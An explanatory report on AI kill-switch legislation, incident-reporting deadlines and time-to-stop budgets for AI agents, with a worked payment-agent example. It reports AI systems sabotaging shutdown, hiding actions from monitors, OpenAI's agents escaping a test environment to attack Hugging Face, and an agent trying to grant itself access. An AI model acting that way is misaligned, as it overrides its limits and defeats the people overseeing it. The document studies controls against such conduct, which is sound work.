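The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these, but only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Covered incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, even if nobody is harmed. They also include unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, damage would reach $100 million in about ten minutes, so an order that depended on that threshold would come too late to prevent much. If the incident were an agent hiding from its monitor, the order could come before any damage.

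Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) quotes a supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who describes the government as able to act when a deployed system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill uses that phrase, but for the graduated measures, such as slowing a system down, that the Secretary must consider requiring companies to have ready. The power to order a halt begins only once an incident occurs.

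The bill sets no maximum time for carrying out the order. A company would have to act "as soon as practicable" to preserve the model and its records, notify users and confirm that it has obeyed. Since it couldn't honestly confirm a halt before carrying it out, this requirement also gives it some reason to halt promptly. Defying an order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it would have good reason to obey. But a fine that grows by the day gives it little reason to finish in ten minutes instead of ten hours. A technical defect that puts a company in breach isn't a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This exception might cover a shutdown function that fails when somebody needs it.

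Covered incidents must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, which began in such a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover an incident like that one. This is arguable, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from theirs. The bill does not define "other structured testing". The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the drafters were probably not thinking of escapes from tests.

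As of 26 November the bill was still in committee. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January.

### California's plan and the White House

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". On 18 September 2026 he told state agencies to study the idea again. The order asked for a report by 16 November on whether a kill switch was feasible but did not impose one, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

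The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends a power that officials could use earlier than the federal one. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they could order a halt on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, without waiting for an incident. The order would take effect at once and stay in force while a court reviewed it, unless the developer won a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.

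According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state's power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. Officials would therefore usually need to learn of the danger, find that the company wasn't acting and then issue the order. Even if this took only a day, the order would have come too late for the attack on Hugging Face, which spread across several of the company's clusters in under 13 hours. The power would be more useful against a harm that continues for days.

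The plan would also require developers to demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models down, which doesn't depend on officials acting quickly. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan reports that independent bodies would test the procedures regularly. The state's report acknowledges that models already running on outside servers are hard to disable. None of this is binding yet. Legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December.

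Other US proposals require even more steps before an AI system is stopped. Under a draft law that Anthropic supports, an independent evaluator who saw a danger of 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then ask a federal judge to block the model's release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. That procedure might suit a planned release, which can wait, but it hardly suits an agent that is already acting. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would create a department that could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet or disabled (Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). Both versions of the act are in committee.

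The White House opposes most of this. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax in the week of Newsom's order, and his Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing before models are released, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes. Critics of stricter rules argue that slowing American developers would make the country less competitive. The voluntary accord that Trump signed with six AI companies in September recommends internal controls and audits but has no provision for halting a system. He has also issued orders intended to limit the states' ability to pass AI laws, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

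The same administration nevertheless caused one of the fastest official stops so far when its June export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It acted without any law on stopping AI, so no rule set what evidence it needed or when the models could return.

### How quickly companies have to report

Reporting rules have much more exact deadlines. The table gives the time allowed for the first report, with cybersecurity rules at the end for comparison.

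| Rule | What a company has to report | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice from December 2027, with the other rules for high-risk systems |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | 15 days, 10 after a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance with a binding duty to report |
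| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| California's November 2026 plan | A wider range of incidents | 48 hours, or 24 for an imminent catastrophic risk | Recommendation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | From 1 January 2027 |
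| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered incidents | 15 days | In committee |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Significant cyber incidents at organisations providing important services | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 for a fuller report | In force through national laws |
| EU's DORA regulation | Major computer incidents at financial firms | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 after becoming aware of it | In force |
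| China's cyber-incident rules | Incidents above a set severity | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 for most others | In force |

Illinois has a law similar to California's, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The US state deadlines may not last. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers, including on incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline of a version that would preserve state laws with stronger protections.

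Companies generally have to report computer breaches much faster than AI incidents, even though one event can be both. If an AI agent attacked an EU bank's systems, the bank would have at most a day to send its first notice, while a developer that signed the code would have five days to report that its model was responsible.

The next table shows each deadline divided by the time some earlier harms took. A value of 400 means the deadline is 400 times as long as the harm took.

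| Harm | Duration | 1 hour | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of PocketOS's database | 9 seconds | 400 | 9,600 | 28,800 | 144,000 |
| Slammer worm infecting over 90 percent of its targets | 10 minutes | 6 | 144 | 432 | 2,160 |
| Knight Capital's trading loss | 45 minutes | 1.3 | 32 | 96 | 480 |
| OpenAI's agents, from one Hugging Face machine to several clusters | Up to 13 hours | 0.08 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 28 |

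A report would have arrived before the harm was complete in only one of the 16 combinations, the one-hour deadline applied to the slowest harm. Even that assumes the clock starts at the first harmful action. Under these rules, it starts when the company becomes aware of the incident or decides that it qualifies, so the time before detection doesn't count toward the deadline.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and disclosed its role one day later. If the reporting period had started when it made that link, the disclosure would have met a deadline of 15 days, 72 hours or 48 hours. OpenAI could therefore have overlooked an attack by its own agents for nine days and still reported on time.

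Shorter reporting deadlines help most when detection is already quick. California's plan would shorten the deadline by 13 days, from 15 days to 48 hours. For the Hugging Face attack, the longest permissible time from first theft to report would fall from 24 days to 11. For Anthropic's earliest incident, which went unnoticed for up to 114 days, it would fall from 129 days to 116, a reduction of only a tenth. Starting the clock at awareness also gives companies a slight reason not to search their records thoroughly, since they don't have to report what they never find. Regulators could reveal the detection delay by requiring every report to include the date of the first harmful action.

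### What reports are for

Comparing reporting deadlines with machine speeds is somewhat unfair, because lawmakers did not design reporting rules to interrupt incidents. Reports help authorities warn other companies, spot patterns across incidents and decide which rules to change, and a few days may be quick enough for that. Very short deadlines also have drawbacks, since the people who would write the report are often trying to contain the incident, and what they know in the first hour may be wrong. NIS2 and DORA deal with this through staged reporting, with a brief warning first and details later.

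The events of July support this defence. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records and halt its cyber evaluations within two days, so one company's report can lead another company to stop its systems. If OpenAI had waited 15 days from 20 July, until 4 August, Anthropic would probably have started its search about two weeks later.

Anthropic learned of the attack from a public statement. Perez notes that reports under the California and New York laws are exempt from public records requests, and that each state publishes only an annual summary. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, and it keeps details of unrepaired security flaws away from attackers. But because the reports are confidential, a report to the state wouldn't have prompted Anthropic's search unless officials had passed on a warning, and neither law tells officials what to do with the reports they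 receive.

The Hugging Face attack might not have triggered a mandatory report. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It covers a model deceiving its developer only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The European reporting duty is also uncertain because, as The Next Web explains, OpenAI says the model that drove the intrusion was internal and had never been on the market. Newsom's agencies recommend widening the range of reportable incidents, and his September order had mentioned loss of control.

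### When a halted system may restart

Perez found no instrument in force that specifies who may authorise a halted system to return to service, or on what evidence. In June, Anthropic and the US government had to work this out between themselves before Fable 5 could return.

The AI Kill Switch Act would provide an appeal but no conditions for restarting. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. Within 60 days of receiving the order, the company could also ask a federal appeals court to review it. The order would have no expiry date. Under California's plan, officials would lift an order once the imminent danger had passed.

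A slow restart makes the original stop harder to justify. Suppose one alarm in 25 is real. Halting before investigating is then justified if an incident does more than 24 times as much damage per minute as the halt costs, provided the halt ends with the investigation. If the investigation takes 30 minutes but the system stays off for five days while its owner appeals, the halt lasts 240 times as long, and the damage per minute would have to be more than 5,760 times the cost (24 × 240). An official who knows this will wait for stronger evidence, and the system will keep running in the meantime.

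Restarting too early is also dangerous, as OpenAI found when it resumed its cyber evaluations in July. Perez proposes that each emergency order state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them. It should also expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. If the Fable 5 directive had expired every seven days, the government would have had to renew it twice, with new evidence each time, to keep the model offline for 19 days. The government disclosed no specific national security finding in June.

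## Setting a time-to-stop requirement

AI laws seldom limit how long a stop may take, and no single limit would suit every system. Engineers in other fields set a separate limit for each plant or machine, based on how quickly its hazard develops.

### Limits derived from the hazard

Chemical engineers use the term "process safety time" for the time to harm. It runs from a failure in the process or its controls to the hazardous event that follows if no protection acts. The 5-tonne vessel described earlier has a process safety time of 21 minutes if it loses its cooling and bursts at 30 degrees above its normal temperature.

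By a common rule of thumb, automatic protection should finish its work within half of the estimated time, in case the estimate is wrong. Here that is 10.5 of the 21 minutes before the vessel bursts. A sensor that starts emergency cooling at 10 degrees above normal responds after 12 minutes, which is too late. One set to 5 degrees responds after about 7 minutes, leaving 3.5 minutes for the cooling to take effect. Designers often assume that an operator needs at least ten minutes to respond to an alarm. An operator acting on the 5-degree alarm might finish at 17 minutes, four minutes before the vessel bursts, so the response has to be automatic.

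The equivalent for cars is the fault-tolerant time interval. ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines it as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. If a faulty lane-keeping motor accelerates a car sideways at 3 m/s² and the lane marking is 0.9 metres away, the car crosses it after √(2 × 0.9 / 3), or about 0.77 seconds.

Switching off the motor after 0.7 seconds would achieve little, because by then the car is drifting sideways at about 2 metres per second. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to start steering back, the motor must be off within about 0.19 seconds. By then the car has moved only 5 centimetres, and it will take 1.5 seconds to drift the remaining 85 centimetres. A limit that ignored the drift after the halt would be four times too long. Detection also has to fit into the 0.19 seconds. Software that checks the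 motor every 10 milliseconds and waits for five bad readings in a row, to avoid false alarms, can take 50 milliseconds to react.

Factories often can't make a machine stop any faster, so they keep people further away from it. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between a dangerous machine and a device that detects people, such as a light curtain, a row of beams that halts the machine when someone reaches through. In its 2010 edition the general formula is

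S = K × T + C

S is the distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from when the person breaks a beam until the machine stops moving. C allows for how far a hand can reach in before the curtain detects it. For a hand, the standard sets K at 2,000 millimetres per second and C at 8 × (d − 14), where d is the smallest object, in millimetres, that the curtain reliably detects.

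If a press stops 0.15 seconds after someone breaks a beam, and the curtain detects objects of 30 millimetres, then

S = 2,000 × 0.15 + 8 × (30 − 14) = 300 + 128 = 428 mm

If brake wear adds 0.03 seconds to the stopping time, the minimum distance rises to 488 millimetres and the curtain is 60 millimetres too close, so the factory has to keep measuring the stopping time. The manufacturer can reduce T but can't choose K, because the standard sets the assumed hand speed.

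### Rules for automated trading

Trading firms already work under numeric rules for fast software. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue they use. This ability, which the regulation calls kill functionality, does not affect trades that have already gone through. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader behind each order, which shortens diagnosis.

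The firm's monitoring system has to raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*, in the rulebook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets the same limit for exchanges and other trading venues. The 2017 regulation's only time limit for people to act on the alert is "as soon as possible". At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, a firm would lose about $850,000 in the five seconds and about $10 million in each minute that people took to respond.

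The regulation therefore also requires limits that act before an order leaves the firm. They cover the price, value and size of each order and the number of messages a firm sends. Once a trading strategy has run a preset number of times, the system must also switch off until a designated employee switches it back on. This would probably have stopped Knight's faulty function, which kept sending orders. A firm can override a block only for a specific trade, in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have checked the trade and a designated person has authorised it.

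The firm must be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and it has to test its arrangements for doing so once a year. It also has to test its systems at twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

The United States has relied on similar limits since 2011 under Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers that trade directly on exchanges. These brokers must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires an overall threshold for each customer and, where appropriate, finer limits by sector or security.

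The rule contains no dollar amounts. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that a broker chooses its own thresholds but should be prepared to show why it chose them and how they meaningfully limit its exposure. The limits must stay under the broker's exclusive control, with narrow exceptions, so a customer can't raise them during the day. The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule was already in force when Knight lost its $460 million, and the SEC used it to bring its case against the firm.

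### A time budget for an AI agent

An operator can use the same approach for an AI agent:

1. List the harms that each of the agent's permissions could cause, including harm from halting it.
2. For each harm, decide how much damage is tolerable, and divide it by the fastest rate the permission allows. The result is the time to harm.
3. Set aside part of that time as a margin. Half, as in chemical plants, is a reasonable start.
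4. Divide the rest among detection, diagnosis, decision and actuation.
5. Measure the real times in unannounced drills.

The second step uses the fastest rate the agent's permissions allow, rather than its normal rate, because a faulty agent may work that fast. An agent that normally sends one email a minute through a service that accepts 1,000 a minute can do damage 1,000 times faster than you would estimate from its records.

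The drill has to cover the whole interval, including the time people need to notice a problem, so staff should not know that a test is coming and the clock should not start at the alert. The operator can have a test program use the agent's credentials to do something forbidden but harmless, and start the clock at its first action. The clock stops when every attempt to act fails. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls such a test a stand-down drill. It recommends running the drill with agents working as a team and giving agents no access to systems until they have passed. The operator should also run some drills at twice the normal load, as trading firms do, since a dashboard that works with ten agents may freeze with 20.

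### A payment agent

In this invented example, a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers from an account holding £2 million. On a normal eight-hour day, the agent pays about 480 invoices of up to £2,000 each, which average £400 and total £192,000. It also pays about 20 larger ones. The bank accepts up to 30 payments a minute from the agent's connection. The directors decide that no incident may cost more than £100,000.

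| Harm | Fastest rate | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|
| One large payment to a fraudster | The whole balance in one instruction | Seconds |
| Many £2,000 payments to a fraudster | 30 × £2,000 = £60,000 a minute | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Paying ordinary invoices twice | 30 × £400 = £12,000 a minute | 8 minutes 20 seconds, or longer if suppliers return the money |
| Emailing the suppliers' bank details to an outsider | The whole list in one message | Seconds |
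| Paying nobody because the agent has halted | Late fees, then suppliers who stop delivering | About two days |

No stopping time can deal with the two harms that take seconds, so the company has to change the agent's permissions. It requires a person to approve every payment above £2,000 and removes the agent's access to email. To deal with the last harm, someone has to be able to pay urgent invoices by hand within two days of a halt.

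That leaves the many £2,000 payments. With half the time kept as a margin, the company has 50 seconds to stop them, which is too short for a person to read an alert and act on it. So it limits the agent to three payments a minute, still three times its normal pace. The fastest loss falls to £6,000 a minute and the time to harm rises to 16 minutes 40 seconds. With the same margin, the company has a little over eight minutes to stop the payments.

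| Stage | Budget | How the company plans to meet it | Typical drill | Slowest drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 minutes | A program compares payments with purchase records and raises an alarm after three that match nothing | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Diagnosis | 3 minutes | The alarm lists the payments and recipients | 3 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Decision | 1 minute | The employee on call may halt the agent without asking anyone | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
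| Actuation | 2 minutes | One command revokes the agent's access to the bank and cancels queued payments | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total | 8 minutes | | 7 minutes | 95 minutes |

Over a year the company runs 20 drills. They take 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 11, 14, 41 and 95 minutes. The median is 7 minutes, within the budget. The average is 13.5 minutes, which would mean a loss of £81,000, still below the directors' limit. But a real incident as slow as the last two drills would have cost £246,000 and £570,000. Both drills happened outside working hours, and in the slowest one the alarm went to an employee on holiday. If the company had reported only the average, it would have concluded that its agent was safe enough, although one drill in ten was too slow to keep losses within the directors' limit.

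Even if all 20 drills had been quick enough, they would be weak evidence, because the true share of slow responses could still be as high as about 14 percent. To show that fewer than one response in 100 is too slow, the company would need about 300 drills without a failure. Drills can reveal that a time budget is unrealistic, but a company can rarely run enough of them to rule out rare slow responses.

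### Limiting what can happen before the stop

The company can't guarantee that somebody will always answer within eight minutes, so it limits the total. The agent may pay out £60,000 and then has to wait until a person has checked the payments. The most it can lose is then

maximum loss = the smaller of (rate × time to stop) and the cap

At £6,000 a minute, the agent reaches the cap after ten minutes. In a 7-minute incident the company loses £42,000, and in a 95-minute one it loses £60,000 instead of £570,000.

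| Limits in force | Fastest loss | Loss in 7 minutes | Loss in 95 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bank's limit on speed | The whole balance at once | £2 million | £2 million |
| Approval above £2,000 | £60,000 a minute | £420,000 | £2 million |
| The same, and three payments a minute | £6,000 a minute | £42,000 | £570,000 |
| The same, and £60,000 between checks | £6,000 a minute, up to the cap | £42,000 | £60,000 |

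How well the cap limits losses depends on the check that resets it. At an average of £400, £60,000 is 150 payments, and an employee who spends ten minutes on them has four seconds for each. An employee who approves them without checking lets the agent pay out another £60,000. It would be better to show the employee a list of totals by recipient, with new recipients at the top.

The cap also has to sit where the agent can't change it, ideally at the bank. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tested agent controls, including a spending ceiling and a pause that ends only when a person approves. He recommends that such controls fail closed, so that an agent halts if its spending counter breaks. A single cap has to cover every agent that uses the account, because ten agents capped at £60,000 each could lose £600,000 between them.

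A cap on the total works here because the company's normal payments are small compared with the loss it can tolerate. A firm that pays out £50 million a day would reach a £100,000 cap about once a minute. That firm needs limits that separate honest payments from harmful ones, and the recipient is the most useful clue because a genuine supplier will usually return a mistaken payment and a fraudster won't.

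For this reason the wholesaler also holds payments to new recipients for one working day. It counts a supplier whose bank details have changed as new, since fraudsters often pose as existing suppliers. These payments now have a time to harm of a day, so even the 95-minute response is quick enough, provided that somebody cancels the held payments. Most suppliers allow 30 days for payment, so the wait matters little. Holding every payment would delay all 500 invoices by a day, although the problem mostly concerns a few of them.

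The approvals also need careful design. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test in which an agent's only job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned a deadline, the agent tried to grant the access itself. The article recommends that an approval cover one action, expire if unused and, for risky actions, depend on something the agent cannot produce, such as a person's fingerprint. An approval step offers no protection if the agent can approve its own actions. Human approvers also make mistakes, so the wholesaler might require two signatures on very large sums.

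The payments industry has used such limits for decades. In *Capability Is Not Permission*, Safahi (2026), who spent much of his career in payments, lists spending limits that the cardholder can't override, expiry dates, and powers of attorney that name the acts they cover. He objects that people give AI agents instructions such as "Handle my inbox", which leave the agent to guess what its owner would allow.

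Expiry dates help because they work even if nobody notices a problem. The wholesaler's two slowest drills fell outside working hours, when the agent has no reason to pay anybody. If its permission expires at 6 p.m. and an employee renews it each morning, an agent that goes wrong at night can't make payments. An agent that goes wrong at 9:05 a.m. could still make them for almost nine hours. To cover the day, the company can have the monitoring program renew the permission every ten minutes, but only if the payments match the purchase records. If the program finds a problem or crashes, the permission lapses within ten minutes, and the agent can pay out at most £60,000 in that time.

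With a new agent, the wholesaler can start with lower limits and raise them as it learns how the agent behaves. It might begin with 48 invoices a day and a cap of £6,000. But rare faults would then take longer to appear. At full volume, a fault that affects one payment in 10,000 would show up after about 21 working days. At a tenth of that volume, it would take about 208 working days, or ten months. The wholesaler would probably raise the limits before then, so it would still need the other controls.

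### What the limits cost

The wholesaler's staff spend about an hour a day on 20 approvals, at three minutes each, and half an hour on the three daily checks of the £60,000 cap. Paying 500 invoices by hand, at two minutes each, would take almost 17 hours, so the agent still saves most of the work. If the company lowered the thresholds so that a person had to approve half of the invoices, the approvals alone would take 12.5 hours.

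Microsoft faced this problem with Azure SRE Agent, which helps maintain cloud systems. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describes a choice between human review, which makes the agent safer but less autonomous, and standing credentials, which keep it autonomous but raise the risk. Microsoft responded by moving the controls out of the model and into the software that runs it.

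Limits also halt legitimate work on busy days. If the wholesaler pays three times its usual volume at the end of the month, the cap trips nine or ten times, and somebody will ask to raise it. Brokers have the same problem. In *Market Access Rule*, the US industry regulator FINRA lists failings it has found, including firms that raised a limit temporarily without making sure it went back down. Others set thresholds that were unreasonable for their business, or relied on several separate control systems without adding up the totals. The wholesaler could give any increase an expiry date, as it does for the agent's other permissions.

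The security company Check Point warns that staff may work around controls they find too sensitive, according to ETN's Finnish report *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* ("An AI agent's kill switch is only the last resort"). Check Point would halt an agent immediately and automatically if an attacker has taken it over, because people can't react fast enough. But it considers it much more common for an agent to pursue its task too eagerly and use a tool or delete a file that it shouldn't. Halting that agent leaves a software migration or a customer's request half finished.

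Check Point, which sells security products, proposes comparing each planned action with the agent's original task, blocking dangerous actions and offering the agent a safe alternative. In its own experiments, run in a research environment, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without security controls. The method suits some cases, such as when the wholesaler's agent tries to pay an invoice twice, but like every other monitor it depends on a program recognising the dangerous action.

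### Disruption from broad shutdowns

A wholesaler that halts its own agent disrupts mostly itself, but governments are considering powers to halt systems that many people use. In *AI Kill Switches*, published in November 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji write that a kill switch can act at many levels, from a single network address or chip to a whole data centre. Broader interventions may cause more collateral damage.

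They also argue that different incidents need different shutdown measures. If a criminal is misusing a commercial AI model, the provider can block their access. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures, which companies would have to coordinate. Whoever orders the shutdown has to know where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

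Answering these questions may take longer than the time budget allows. Officials could answer some of them before an emergency, such as whom to call at each cloud provider, but the hardest question is usually the source of the incident, as it was in the attack on Hugging Face. An official who orders a halt without knowing the source has to make it broad. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) calls it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

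Finer controls reduce this problem. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. The operator can save the company-wide halt for an emergency.

### Is a stop requirement still needed?

Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon's cloud business AWS, argued on 23 November that safer AI depends on better engineering and not on a kill switch. "No one relies on the emergency brake as their main source of protection," he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*. He wants engineers to build systems that control the outcome whatever is running inside them. He says an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. He also calls for developers to stress-test these controls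 and monitor their models continuously.

In the worked example, the wholesaler's worst harms took seconds, and only a change in permissions could prevent them. The same was true of the deletion of PocketOS's database.

Garman also has a commercial interest, since AWS offers tools for restricting agents. The Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) quotes Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who says that AWS can give an agent its own identity, restrict it and record what it does. She says large companies will also have agents on other clouds and platforms and need to govern them together, which she doesn't think the industry has fully worked out. When one provider supplies both the infrastructure and the security, she advises customers to have their own way to test the controls.

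The case for still requiring a stop is that permissions and isolation fail too, as they did at PocketOS and in OpenAI's tests. A general stop also works against harms that nobody foresaw when setting permissions. Perez argues that failure is normal in complex, tightly coupled systems and that the law should prepare for it. He would require companies to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each place where it can be halted. He would also let authorities order infrastructure-level interruptions and add safeguards for when the stop itself fails.

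Garman's car analogy can also support Perez. Drivers rarely need the emergency brake, but the law requires cars to have one, and the annual British roadworthiness test checks it. Garman doesn't propose removing the emergency brake, and Perez doesn't propose relying on it alone, so they differ mainly over what lawmakers should concentrate on. Permissions probably prevent more harm per hour of work, because they work without anyone noticing a problem. But companies that limit their agents badly still need a stop requirement, and those that limit them well have little trouble meeting it.

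A legal requirement could follow the trading rules by fixing time limits for steps a program can do, such as the five-second alert, and requiring operators to derive, justify and test the rest. The hard part is setting the tolerable loss. The wholesaler's directors can choose £100,000 because the money is theirs. If an agent could break into other companies' systems, its operator would have an incentive to tolerate too much, just as some brokers set unreasonable thresholds. Under ISO 13855, the owner of a press doesn't choose the hand speed assumed in the safety calculation. A regulator could similarly set the tolerable harm to outsiders, let the operator divide up the time, and ask for the results of the slowest drills.
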